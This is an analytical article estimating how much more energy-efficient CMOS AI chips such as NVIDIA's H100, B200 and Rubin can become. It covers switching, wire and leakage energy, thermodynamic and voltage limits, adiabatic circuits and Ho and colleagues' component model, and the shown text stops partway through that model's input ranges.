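# How much more energy-efficient CMOS-based AI chips can become

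## What is being estimated, and where an AI chip's energy goes

AI chips are processors that run neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. Most large AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA's GPUs are the usual point of comparison. Nearly all AI chips are made in CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), the silicon technology used in almost every digital chip, which pairs two kinds of transistor. A chip's energy efficiency is the number of operations it performs per joule of electricity. In AI, the operation usually counted is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a binary form of scientific notation. Efficiency is then measured in FLOP/J, while FLOP/s measures speed. Because a watt is one joule per second, a chip advertised at 1 TOPS/W (a trillion operations per second per watt) performs 10^12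 operations per joule.

Computers have become more energy-efficient for as long as they have existed. Published estimates of how much more efficient CMOS can become range from about tenfold to about ten-thousandfold. Physics accounts for part of that range, and much of the rest comes from differences in what the estimators count.

Forecasters of AI progress care how much more efficient chips can become because the supply and price of power limit how much computation anyone can buy, however cheap the chips are. In 2023 that limit was still some way off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated that five years of electricity for one NVIDIA H100 would cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price.

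### How a CMOS gate uses energy

A logic gate is a small group of transistors that computes a simple function of ones and zeros, such as AND. Its output wire and the inputs of the other gates it leads to together act as a small capacitor, which stores electric charge. The output is a one when this capacitor is charged and a zero when it is empty. In CMOS, some of the gate's transistors can connect the output to the power supply, which charges it, and complementary transistors can connect it to ground, which discharges it. The gate's inputs determine which path conducts, so a CMOS chip computes by charging and discharging these capacitors.

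Charging a capacitor of capacitance C to a voltage V takes a charge of CV. The supply delivers that charge at voltage V, so it provides an energy of CV². Half of this, ½CV², is stored in the capacitor, and the transistor's resistance turns the other half into heat. When the output later drops to zero, the stored half becomes heat too. A full cycle therefore uses CV², or ½CV² for each change of state, and this is the switching energy. Because it depends on the square of the voltage, lowering the voltage is the most effective way for a designer to reduce it. Going from roughly 0.7 V, a typical supply today, to 0.35 V would cut switching energy to a quarter. But transistors need some minimum voltage to turn on and off properly, which limits how far designers can lower it.

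A chip's wires, or interconnect, often matter more to its energy use than its transistors. Capacitance per unit length hardly changes as chips shrink. Ho and colleagues found values of about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 through 2022. At 0.7 V, each change of state on a one-centimetre wire uses about half a picojoule (½ × 2 pF × 0.49 V²). Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but a modern chip contains kilometres of wire, and the total length keeps growing. A 2004 study that Ho and colleagues cite attributed about half of a processor's switching power to wires. They infer from the scaling of wires and transistors that the wires' share has probably since become the larger one, but they do not measure it.

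Leakage is the current that flows through a transistor that is switched off, so it uses energy even when the chip isn't computing. The amount depends heavily on the type of transistor. Ho and colleagues calculated two cases for the H100, which has 80 billion transistors and a power rating of 700 W. If each transistor leaked 10 nanoamperes, a figure reported for conventional flat transistors, the chip would lose 520 W before doing any work. FinFETs, which became popular in the 2010s, have an upright, fin-shaped channel that the gate can control from several sides. With the leakage reported for one FinFET, the loss would be about 0.01 W. Real processors lie between the two. One 2014 study attributed less than 2% of a processor's energy to leakage.

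The table gives rough energies for single events in modern chips, which Ho and colleagues compiled from earlier literature. A picojoule (pJ) is 10^-12 J, a femtojoule (fJ) is 10^-15 J, and an attojoule (aJ) is 10^-18 J. DRAM is external memory for data that do not fit on the processor.

| Event | Energy | Relative to one 16-bit operation |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage of one transistor during one switching time (100 picoseconds) | about 1 aJ | 0.000007 |
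| Switching one gate | 100 aJ to 100 fJ | 0.0007 to 0.7 |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | about 150 fJ | 1 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 600 fJ | 4 |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | about 5 pJ | 33 |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1 to 10 pJ | 7 to 67 |

Ho and colleagues offer these values as illustrations, and some of them are loose, as the thousandfold range for a gate shows, but their ordering is robust. Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM takes about 80 pJ, roughly as much energy as 530 operations on it. The whole H100 chip uses about 0.7 pJ per 16-bit operation at its rated speed and power. If the table's 150 fJ per operation applies to the H100, arithmetic takes about a fifth of the chip's energy, and data movement, control circuits and other overheads take the rest.

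### Matrix multiplication and precision

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (the values learned in training) and adds up the products. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and performs a million multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. By convention, a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the layer takes two million FLOP. This calculation is a matrix-vector product, or a matrix-matrix product when the chip processes many input lists together. NVIDIA says in a technical description of its Blackwell Ultra chip that such work makes up the vast majority of neural-network computation. Its GPUs have dedicated circuits, called Tensor Cores, that multiply small matrices in one instruction.

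The regularity of AI computation saves energy because one control circuit can steer many multipliers, and a weight fetched once can serve many inputs. By the table's figures, a 16-bit weight must take part in several hundred operations before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the fetch. Some AI tasks reuse weights far less. A chatbot writing for a single user must fetch nearly every weight again for each word or word fragment, and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) concludes that data movement increasingly determines efficiency, even though matrix multiplication remains the central operation.

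Precision is the number of bits that a chip uses for each number. The common formats in AI are FP16, FP8 and FP4, which use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Lowering precision reduces the energy used for arithmetic more than any other energy use, because a simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. A 4-bit integer multiplier needs 16 AND gates for this step, and a 16-bit one needs 256. Ho and colleagues therefore assume that an ideal FP16 operation uses 16 times as much energy as an ideal FP4 operation. The energy for moving a number falls only in proportion to its bits, so moving an FP4 number takes a quarter as much energy as moving an FP16 number.

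Four bits can represent only 16 values, which on their own are too coarse for most networks. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format adds a shared 8-bit scale factor for each block of 16 numbers and a 32-bit factor for the whole array, bringing storage to about 4.5 bits per number. NVIDIA reports accuracy often within about 1% of FP8. FP4 operations therefore do real AI work on recent chips, but a FLOP count treats each one as equal to an FP16 operation, even though it does less work.

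### Rated efficiency of current chips

A chip's rated efficiency is the peak speed on its data sheet divided by its rated power. NVIDIA often quotes speeds "with sparsity", which assume that a set share of a network's weights, typically two in every four, are zero, so the hardware can skip them. Most networks do not meet that condition, so the table below uses only speeds without sparsity, or dense speeds. For the H100, dense speeds are half of those listed on the data sheet, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page.

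The newest generation on sale is Rubin, which NVIDIA sells in racks called Vera Rubin. The racks brought in $20 billion in their first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The GPU's power rating is uncertain. NVIDIA's June 2026 data sheet lists no rating in its specifications, but NVIDIA assumes 1,800 W per GPU in a footnote about a four-GPU version. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives a final rating of 2,300 W. The table shows both figures. The other rows come from NVIDIA's H100 specifications, its Blackwell data sheet (NVIDIA, 2025) for the B200, and its page on the 72-GPU rack that houses the B300, also known as Blackwell Ultra.

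| GPU and rated power | FP16 (10^12 FLOP/J) | FP8 (10^12 FLOP/J) | FP4 (10^12 FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | none |
| B200 in an eight-GPU server, 1,000 W | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| B200 in a 72-GPU rack, 1,200 W | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| B300 in a 72-GPU rack, 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin at 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

From the H100 to Rubin, rated efficiency rose by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6 at FP16, depending on Rubin's power, and by a factor of 2.7 to 3.4 at FP8. Comparing the H100's FP16 efficiency with Rubin's FP4 efficiency gives a factor of 11 to 14. The B300 is less efficient than the B200 at FP16 and FP8 because NVIDIA raised the power and the FP4 speed but left the other speeds unchanged.

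### Headroom and the three choices behind it

Headroom is the ratio of an estimated maximum efficiency to the efficiency of a named baseline chip. For the ratio to be meaningful, an estimator has to specify the operation, the baseline chip and the system boundary.

Suppose the maximum is 10^14 FP4 operations per joule, a round number used only for illustration. The headroom is then 11-fold over a B200 in an eight-GPU server and between 5- and 7-fold over Rubin. The H100 has no FP4 mode, so its headroom depends on how FP4 operations are converted to FP16. Dividing the maximum by the H100's FP16 efficiency without converting gives 71-fold. Counting 16 FP4 operations as one FP16 operation gives 4.4-fold. The best-known estimate of this type, the roughly 200-fold headroom of Ho and colleagues, includes that factor of 16 and uses the H100 as its baseline. Counting a multiply-accumulate as one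 operation instead of two introduces another factor of two.

The maximum also depends on the kind of machine assumed. Ho and colleagues consider only the current paradigm, in which digital logic represents information as electric charge and turns nearly all of its signal energy into heat, and memory is separate from the processor. They exclude analog computing, optical links and circuits that recover their signal energy. An estimate that includes any of these can be much higher without contradicting theirs.

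A chip's efficiency figure depends on the system boundary, which sets which components' power is counted. Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues (2026) report in *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* that efficiency claims for optical processors are often criticized because researchers have no consensus on which power draws to include. The same problem applies to GPUs. An eight-GPU B300 server from NVIDIA draws 14.5 kW and performs 1.08 × 10^17 dense FP4 operations per second, or 7.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J. The cloud provider Verda lists this version of the B300 at 1.1 kW per GPU, so counting only the eight GPUs' power raises the server's efficiency to 12.3 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

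The gap is wider for a whole data centre. In December 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPUs draw about 40% of an AI data centre's power at peak operation. It multiplied three overhead factors: 1.53 for the rest of the server, including ordinary processors, storage and links between chips; 1.14 for network switches and other computing equipment; and 1.4 for the building's cooling, lighting and power-conversion losses. The data centre therefore draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, with 41% going to the GPUs, 22% to the rest of the servers, 9% to other computing equipment and 29% to the building. Epoch AI took the two equipment factors from NVIDIA's specifications and reference designs for B200 racks, and the building factor from the average of two industry figures, so a particular site may differ a good deal.

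A GPU ten times as efficient would therefore cut a data centre's electricity use by only 37%, if the centre does the same work and everything else draws as much power as before. The GPUs' use would fall from 41% of the original total to 4%, a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency for the site. This somewhat understates the saving, because GPUs that use less energy also need less cooling. If the building's overhead shrinks in proportion to the computing equipment's energy use, the saving rises to 52% and the gain to 2.1-fold. Even a GPU that used no energy would bring only a 2.3-fold gain on that assumption, unless processors, memory and networks also improved.

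Epoch AI estimated that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW. This includes a multiplier of 2.5 for these overheads, so the chips themselves account for about 12 GW. NVIDIA assumes a much smaller overhead for its newest generation. On its product page for the Vera Rubin rack, it puts 40,000 GPUs in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW per GPU including overheads. Epoch AI's multiplier would give 4.4 kW for a GPU rated at 1,800 W. Better cooling may explain some of the difference, but 2.5 kW is so close to the rating that the GPUs on such a site probably do not all draw full power at once.

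## Limits from thermodynamics and transistor physics

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit, which means forcing it into a known state whatever it held before, releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The scale of random thermal energy, kT, is about 4.1 × 10^-21 J at room temperature, so the Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 J per bit, or 0.0029 aJ. An H100 at its rated speed and power uses about 250 million times as much energy for one 16-bit operation, but conventional CMOS can close only a small part of that gap.

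The Landauer limit, the minimum heat released per erased bit, is proportional to temperature, but refrigeration cancels the benefit of a colder chip. At −269°C (about 4 K), the limit is roughly a seventieth of its value at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 J of work to move each joule of that heat to room temperature, so the total stays the same. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at this temperature and uses an estimated five times the Landauer limit. Including the refrigerator's energy considerably reduces the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over current chips.

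### From one bit to a working gate

A transistor that switched with only kT ln 2 of energy would be useless, because thermal motion would keep flipping it. The chance that a random fluctuation exceeds an energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT), so reliability improves very quickly as E grows. Suppose a chip has 80 billion transistors and a 1.83 GHz clock, like the H100, and every transistor has one chance to fail in each clock cycle. At 40 kT the chip would make about 600 errors a second, and at 60 kT about one every nine days.

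*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical minimum energy per switching event at about 100 kT, or 0.4 aJ. Ho and colleagues use a wider range of 0.03 to 1 aJ, about 7 to 240 kT. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so Mamaluy and colleagues think hardware for them could go below their minimum.

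Real transistors use far more energy per switch than the reliability floor. In the most advanced type, the gate wraps around a stack of thin silicon sheets. Mamaluy and colleagues calculated a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads from simulations, which gives a CV² of 31 attojoules (aJ) at 0.7 V. Allowing for stray capacitance, they estimated the switching energy at 30 to 50 aJ, roughly 100 times the floor.

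In a working chip, a transistor also has to drive other transistors. A logic node is a gate's output wire and everything connected to it. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) estimated that a node takes 30 to 40 times as much energy as the transistor channels in the gate. The extra energy charges the wires, the inputs of the gates that follow and stray capacitance inside the gate. Designers also make some transistors larger than the minimum to drive these loads.

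Multiplying the 30 to 50 aJ of Mamaluy and colleagues by this overhead gives 0.9 to 2 fJ, but that probably counts some capacitance twice. Frank and Edwards start from the smaller energy of the channels alone and arrive at about 0.24 fJ for a node at the end of the industry roadmap, in the 2030s.

| Event | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.0029 aJ | 1 |
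| Switching reliably (100 kT) | 0.4 aJ | 140 |
| Switching one modern transistor | 30 to 50 aJ | 10,000 to 17,000 |
| Switching one logic node, end of roadmap | 240 aJ | 84,000 |
| One 8-bit operation on Rubin, at rated efficiency | 0.10 to 0.13 pJ | 36 to 46 million |

### Why the voltage cannot fall much further

Lowering the supply voltage would bring a node closer to the floor faster than any other change, but how far it can drop is limited because a transistor never turns off completely. Electrons must cross an energy barrier to get through the transistor, and the gate voltage sets the barrier's height. Thermal motion always gives a few electrons enough energy to cross, and their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises.

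As a result, a conventional transistor below its threshold voltage (roughly, the gate voltage at which it turns on) needs at least (kT/q) ln 10 of gate voltage to change its current tenfold, where q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature this is about 60 mV. Defects and other imperfections make real transistors need more, according to *Computational Design of Two-Dimensional MoSi2N4 Family Field-Effect Transistor* (2025), although a few unconventional types can need less.

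An on-current 10,000 times the off-current requires a gate-voltage swing of at least 240 mV, and a ratio of a million requires at least 360 mV. If designers lower the supply voltage but not the threshold voltage, the transistors conduct less current and the chip slows down. If they lower the threshold too, leakage rises tenfold for every 60 mV it drops. Supply voltages have largely stopped falling because neither option is attractive.

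Logic gates can still function at much lower voltages. Each gate must restore the signal it receives so that small errors die out along a chain of gates. This requires a gain above one, meaning a small change in input voltage produces a larger change in output voltage. For an ideal CMOS inverter, the gate that turns a one into a zero and vice versa, the gain at the midpoint is e^(qV/2kT) − 1. It exceeds one only when the supply voltage V is above 2 ln 2 × kT/q, or about 36 mV at room temperature.

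Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues (2004), in *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling*, credit the 36 mV limit to Richard Swanson and James Meindl but cite a later paper, Meindl and Davis (2000), *The fundamental limit on binary switching energy for terascale integration (TSI)*. The earlier work, Swanson and Meindl (1972), *Ion-implanted complementary MOS transistors in low-voltage circuits*, put the smallest working supply voltage at about 8kT/q, or 0.2 V. Meindl and Davis also derived kT ln 2 as the minimum energy for switching an ideal inverter. The two limits are consistent because charging a capacitor to 36 mV with a single electron stores ½qV, which equals kT ln 2.

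Experiments have come close to the minimum voltage. Zhai and colleagues calculated a minimum of 48 mV for a process in which the current changes tenfold every 90 mV, and a simulated chain of inverters worked at that voltage. *Supply-Voltage Scaling Close to the Fundamental Limit Under Process Variations* reports real chains of 1,000 inverters that ran at 50 and 60 mV, with a measured switching energy as low as 21.3 aJ per cycle.

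Circuits use the least energy at higher voltages than these, because slower circuits leak for longer. Zhai and colleagues showed this by simulating a chain of 50 inverters in an older, 180-nanometre process. Switching energy fell with the square of the supply voltage. Below the threshold voltage, however, the time a signal took to pass through the chain grew exponentially as the voltage fell, while the leakage current fell much less. Total energy was lowest at 200 mV, and leakage energy overtook switching energy at 180 mV.

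In this model, the best voltage depends on how many gates leak for each one that switches, but not on the threshold. Raising the threshold cuts leakage current but slows the circuit by the same factor, so the leakage energy per operation stays the same. Every gate in the 50-inverter example switches once per cycle. If each switched in only one cycle out of ten, a common assumption for real chips, the model's equation would give a best voltage of about 320 mV.

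Lowering the supply voltage from 0.7 V to 0.2 V would cut switching energy 12-fold. Practical logic uses higher voltages mainly because it is faster and more reliable there. When the supply is below the transistors' threshold voltage, the ratio of on current to off current is smaller, so outputs do not get as close to a clean one or zero. *Optimizing Energy Efficiency in Subthreshold RISC-V Cores* (2025) describes a library of logic gates for such voltages that allows no more than two transistors in series between an output and either supply line, which rules out many useful gates. Small manufacturing differences also matter more, because current depends exponentially on voltage in this range.

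Designers can make up for slow circuits by running more of them in parallel. But splitting up a task adds overhead, and Pinckney, Dreslinski and colleagues (2013) point out that this sets a minimum energy, which lowering the voltage further can't reduce. Zhai and colleagues found that for everyday programs on a 1.8 V processor, being able to go below about 0.55 V saved little more energy. At that voltage, the processor ran at a tenth of its full speed. Those programs left the processor idle much of the time. Owners of AI chips usually want to keep them busy, which leaves less room to save energy by running them more slowly.

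### How close conventional CMOS is to thermal noise

In a slide presentation of preliminary results, Michael Frank (then at Sandia) and Edwards used these constraints to estimate how much more efficient conventional CMOS could become. They started from the international industry roadmap, in which switching energy falls only about twofold between 2022 and 2037. They judged that it could fall perhaps another fourfold before thermal noise became a problem, for a total of about 8-fold. Elsewhere in the slides they round this to 10-fold, and their conclusion gives a range of 2- to 12-fold.

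This headroom is for switching one logic node, relative to 2022 transistors. It covers logic and its nearby wires, but not external memory or links between chips. The upper end comes from lowering the supply voltage to 0.245 V, which would reduce the energy per node 6-fold, from 240 to 40 aJ. An optimum well below the threshold voltage would reduce it 25-fold, but Frank and Edwards doubt that such a circuit would work, because the energy in each transistor channel would be deep in the range where thermal noise matters.

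How firm this limit is depends on which energy has to exceed the noise. At 0.245 V, Frank and Edwards put the energy of one channel at about 27 kT, well below the 100 kT floor, but the whole node holds far more. Thermal noise on a capacitor is typically √(kT/C), or about 2.5 mV for a node that uses 40 aJ at 0.245 V, which is only 1% of the signal. Frank and Edwards raise the question of whether fluctuations in the channels could disturb a transistor on short timescales, but they have not modelled it. Their 8- to 10-fold figure is better read as the point where problems may start than as a firm limit.

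A limit on switching energy also does not cap the efficiency of a whole computer. Frank and Edwards compared two supercomputers that each ranked first in the world, ASCI Red in 1997 and Frontier in 2022. Operations per joule rose about 41,600-fold. The minimum energy of a gate fell about 200-fold, from 1 fJ to 5 aJ, so architecture accounts for the remaining factor of about 208. Better arrangement of the same transistors has therefore contributed about as much as better transistors, but their estimate does not cover how much improvement from architecture remains.

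### Converting the Landauer limit to FLOP/J

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a much larger number. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined how far chips could improve if AI systems took over their design. It calls the piece a rough research note.

At the Landauer limit, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate results. Dividing the erasures per joule by 10 gives Forethought's limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Current chips reach about 10^13 FLOP/J, so efficiency could improve by a factor of about 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, which the note's summary gives as about 6. Forethought expects about 2 of these to be achievable within the current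 paradigm, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 200-fold improvement.

The baseline is reasonable, since it is close to Rubin's rated FP8 efficiency. The 10 erasures are harder to defend, because a conventional multiplier loses information at every gate, not only at its output. The 4-bit integer multiplier that Ho and colleagues use as a reference has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, or 368 transistors. An 8-bit version of the same design needs 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. If a full adder counts as five simple gates and a half adder as two, the 8-bit version has 320 gates, and each operation overwrites their previous outputs.

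The next table shows what happens to Forethought's limit with 300 gates per operation and more realistic switching energies.

| Assumption for one 8-bit operation | Limit (FLOP/J) | Headroom over 10^13 FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at kT ln 2 (Forethought) | 3 × 10^19 | 3 million |
| 300 erasures at kT ln 2 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 120,000 |
| 300 switching events at 100 kT | 8 × 10^15 | 800 |
| 300 switching events at 30 to 50 aJ | 7 to 11 × 10^13 | 7 to 11 |

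Gates that keep the same output from one operation to the next use almost no energy. Ho and colleagues assume that only a tenth of transistors switch, which would raise the values in the table's last three rows tenfold. On the other hand, the table leaves out control circuits, memory and all but the shortest wires. Even so, the number of gates and the need for reliability together reduce Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude by 2.5 to 3.5.

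A machine could perform the multiplication with 10 erasures if it did every intermediate step reversibly and erased only the final 8 or so bits. Forethought describes its figure as a limit for non-reversible computing and says reversible computing could exceed it, but its count of erasures already assumes a largely reversible multiplier.

### Why a published gap of 100- to 10,000-fold shrinks

Mamaluy and colleagues set a target of 1 to 100 fJ per operation for future AI hardware. Their baseline for current systems built around GPUs and similar chips is 10 to 100 pJ per operation, measured at the wall plug. They describe the target as 10^2 to 10^4 times below current systems, but comparing the extremes of the two ranges gives 10^2 to 10^5.

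The baseline is far above the rated energy of GPUs at 8-bit precision, as the next table shows. The table's last row multiplies Rubin's figure by 2.44, Epoch AI's overhead factor for a whole data centre.

| Baseline | Energy per operation | Ratio to the target of 1 to 100 fJ |
|---|---|---|
| Mamaluy and colleagues' current systems | 10 to 100 pJ | 100 to 100,000 |
| H100, FP8, chip only | 0.36 pJ | 4 to 360 |
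| Rubin, FP8, chip only | 0.10 to 0.13 pJ | 1 to 130 |
| Rubin, FP8, whole data centre | 0.25 to 0.32 pJ | 2.5 to 320 |

At its rated speed, Rubin has almost reached the less demanding end of the target range. Real workloads run slower, but Rubin would have to run at less than one-thirtieth of its rated speed, while drawing full power, for its data-centre figure to reach 10 pJ. Part of the discrepancy probably arises because Mamaluy and colleagues take their energies for arithmetic and memory access from a 2014 paper. Their memory figures run to hundreds of picojoules per number fetched, but GPUs use each fetched number many times, which lowers the memory energy per operation.

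Mamaluy and colleagues' target range of 10^2 to 10^4 is for what they call "Beyond-Digital-CMOS" hardware. They argue that better digital switches alone cannot reach it, because a digital multiply-accumulate involves thousands of switching events. At 30 to 50 aJ each, 1,000 events take 30 to 50 fJ and 10,000 take 0.3 to 0.5 pJ, excluding the energy used by long wires. The researchers look instead to analog circuits that replace those events with a few charge transfers. Their reasoning suggests that digital CMOS will fall short of most of the target range.

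### How adiabatic circuits avoid the limit

All the limits above assume that a circuit turns its signal energy into heat each time it switches. Adiabatic circuits, which use ordinary CMOS transistors, recover most of that energy. A conventional gate loses ½CV² because it connects an empty capacitor to the full supply voltage. In an adiabatic circuit, the supply voltage rises gradually and the capacitor's voltage follows it closely. The voltage across the transistor stays small, so little energy turns into heat. When the supply ramps down, the charge flows back into it.

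Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the loss for a ramp of duration T as (RC/T) × CV², where R is the resistance of the charging path. This holds when T is much longer than RC, the circuit's natural charging time. A ramp of 10 RC loses a tenth of CV², which is a fifth of the conventional ½CV², and a ramp of 100 RC loses a hundredth of CV². Doubling the ramp time halves this loss, but in practice leakage sets a minimum, because a slower circuit leaks for longer in every cycle. Frank and Edwards put the best operating point where leakage accounts for half of the total loss.

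Recovering the charge also requires reversible logic. An AND gate outputs zero for three of its four possible inputs, so the inputs can't be determined from a zero. An adiabatic circuit that discards the inputs has no controlled path for returning their charge and has to dump it. Thornton points out that this dissipates a full CV², not kT ln 2. Reversibility therefore starts to save energy at the scale of ordinary switching, which he estimates is about six orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit. The Toffoli gate is a reversible alternative to AND. It passes two bits through unchanged and flips a third if both are ones, so applying it twice restores the original bits.

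Frank and Edwards modelled the potential gain from adiabatic logic with approximate transistor data for six roadmap generations, from 2022 to 2037. They looked for the voltage, frequency and gate density that gave the most switching events per second within a given area and power budget. At 0.01 W per die and 0.245 V, an adiabatic node lost about 0.1 aJ per switching event, roughly 400 times less than the 40 aJ lost by a conventional node at the same voltage. The gain was about 100-fold over conventional logic at its own best voltage, which may be too low to work reliably.

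This result depends on low power. Cutting the power 100-fold slows a conventional circuit 100-fold, because it uses the same energy per operation at any speed, but slows an adiabatic circuit only 10-fold, because its energy per operation falls as it slows. The adiabatic circuit's advantage therefore grows as power density falls. An H100 gives off 700 W from about 8 cm² of silicon, thousands of times the power density at which Frank and Edwards found the 400-fold gain. At the H100's power density, their scaling would give a gain of only about 4-fold. This is a rough extrapolation, and their model also leaves out leakage through the transistors' gates and the extra circuitry that reversible logic needs.

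To save energy without losing throughput, a chip maker would have to add silicon. Cutting the energy per operation tenfold makes circuits roughly ten times slower, so maintaining throughput takes roughly ten times as many of them. Most adiabatic designs also carry every signal on two complementary wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors by Thornton's estimate. Reversible logic needs still more circuitry to hold intermediate results until it can undo them. According to 2023 figures from Ho and colleagues, electricity for an H100 costs far less than the chip. Buying many times more silicon to save most of that electricity would therefore not pay unless power were so scarce that its price hardly mattered.

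Savings vary widely in other simulations. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) found savings of up to about 5-fold over conventional logic, at reduced frequencies and raised supply voltages. Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) estimated savings of about 10-fold with a pessimistic model of 32-nanometre transistors, and up to roughly 10,000-fold with future low-leakage transistors. Speed and leakage explain much of this variation. Thornton warns that an adiabatic circuit's energy figure is meaningless without the circuit's throughput, since slowing the circuit down can always improve the figure.

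### What test chips have achieved

*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have built adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a design of commercial complexity, which DeBenedictis blames on the power supply. Charge still has to move in and out of the same gates and wires in every cycle, so the supply must take back and return about as much power as a conventional version of the chip would consume. Inductors do this by storing energy in a current, but they lose some of it.

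Engineers rate inductors by a quality factor, Q, which equals 2π times the stored energy divided by the energy lost per cycle. A 400-fold energy saving would need a Q of at least about 2,500, even if the logic lost nothing. Frank and Edwards report a Q of about 3,000 for a resonator designed at Sandia, but only in simulations with a simple load.

DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which would have to be kept cold. One layer of them could supply a small quantum-computer control chip, which uses at most 165 mW and already operates at 4 K. Converting a chip like NVIDIA's B200 would take hundreds of layers.

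The most advanced test chip so far is Ice River, from the London start-up Vaire Computing. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 tests it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank, who had joined Vaire by then, said it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on one piece of silicon.

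Three months earlier, Kahn (2025) had reported that Vaire's first component tests suggested energy savings of about 50%. The two figures may describe different circuits. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors at 500 MHz of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. If these are ratios of conventional to adiabatic energy use, they correspond to savings of 44% and 29%.

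The adder is more relevant to AI, and its 1.4-fold gain is far below 400-fold. Vaire did not try to maximize this gain. Hannah Earley, a co-founder, told eeNews Europe that the team put most of its effort into the power supply and kept the logic simple, with only adders and shift registers (chains of one-bit memories). Vaire's second chip is meant to compete with conventional chips on power, performance and area.

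## A component-by-component estimate of the best possible CMOS processor

Ho and colleagues used a short model to estimate their 200-fold headroom. They estimated the least energy that transistors and wires could use for one operation, added the two, and compared the total with an H100's. Most earlier estimates covered only the transistors, and few had an uncertainty range. One from 2005 put the limit for the technology of its time at about 10^10 64-bit operations per joule. Supercomputers have since passed it (Frank and Edwards give 5.2 × 10^10 for Frontier), but because the estimate had no range, it is hard to say whether it was wrong or the technology had changed.

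### The two formulas

The model has one formula for transistors and one for wires:

E_transistor = Q_S × N_T

E_wire = C_L × L × N × V²

Q_S is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N_T is the number of transistors that switch per operation. In the wire formula, C_L is the capacitance per unit length, L is the average length of a charged wire, N is the number of wires charged per operation, and V is the supply voltage. Multiplying C_L by L gives the capacitance of one wire. Ho and colleagues use CV² instead of ½CV² to cover both charging and discharging the wire. The maximum efficiency in FLOP/J is 1 divided by the sum of the transistor and wire energies per operation.

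The estimate is for a 4-bit operation at about room temperature. Ho and colleagues chose 4 bits because lower precision uses less energy and some neural networks already tolerate it.

They leave out several smaller losses, such as the current that runs straight from the supply to ground when both of a gate's paths briefly conduct during switching. They expect this to change the total by a factor of 1.5 at most. A follow-up post, *Microprocessors and the skin effect*, examines another possible loss. Fast-changing currents crowd towards the surface of a wire, which raises its resistance. At 1 GHz, however, the current in copper flows to a depth of about 2 micrometres, and the wires on a chip are 10 to 100 times thinner than that, so the effect is negligible.

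### Where the ranges come from

Each input is a range. The midpoints below are geometric means (the square root of the product of the two ends), so each lies halfway between the ends on a logarithmic scale.

| Input | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch (Q_S) | 0.03 to 1 aJ | 0.17 aJ |
| Transistors switched per operation (N_T) | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per unit length (C_L) | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | 0.63 pF/cm |
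| Average wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires charged per operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

**Energy per switch.** Ho and colleagues start from the Landauer limit and raise it by one to two orders of magnitude for reliability. Other papers had put the minimum between 0.03 and 0.6 aJ, and Ho and colleagues widened that range slightly. The midpoint of their range is about 42 kT. At that energy, a chip with the H100's transistor count and clock speed would make roughly 100 random errors a second. Frank (2005), in *Nanocomputing Technology Requirements*, set the reliability limit at 100 kT, or 0.4 aJ. He also thought leakage might keep ordinary transistors from going below about 5 aJ, 29 times Ho and colleagues' midpoint.

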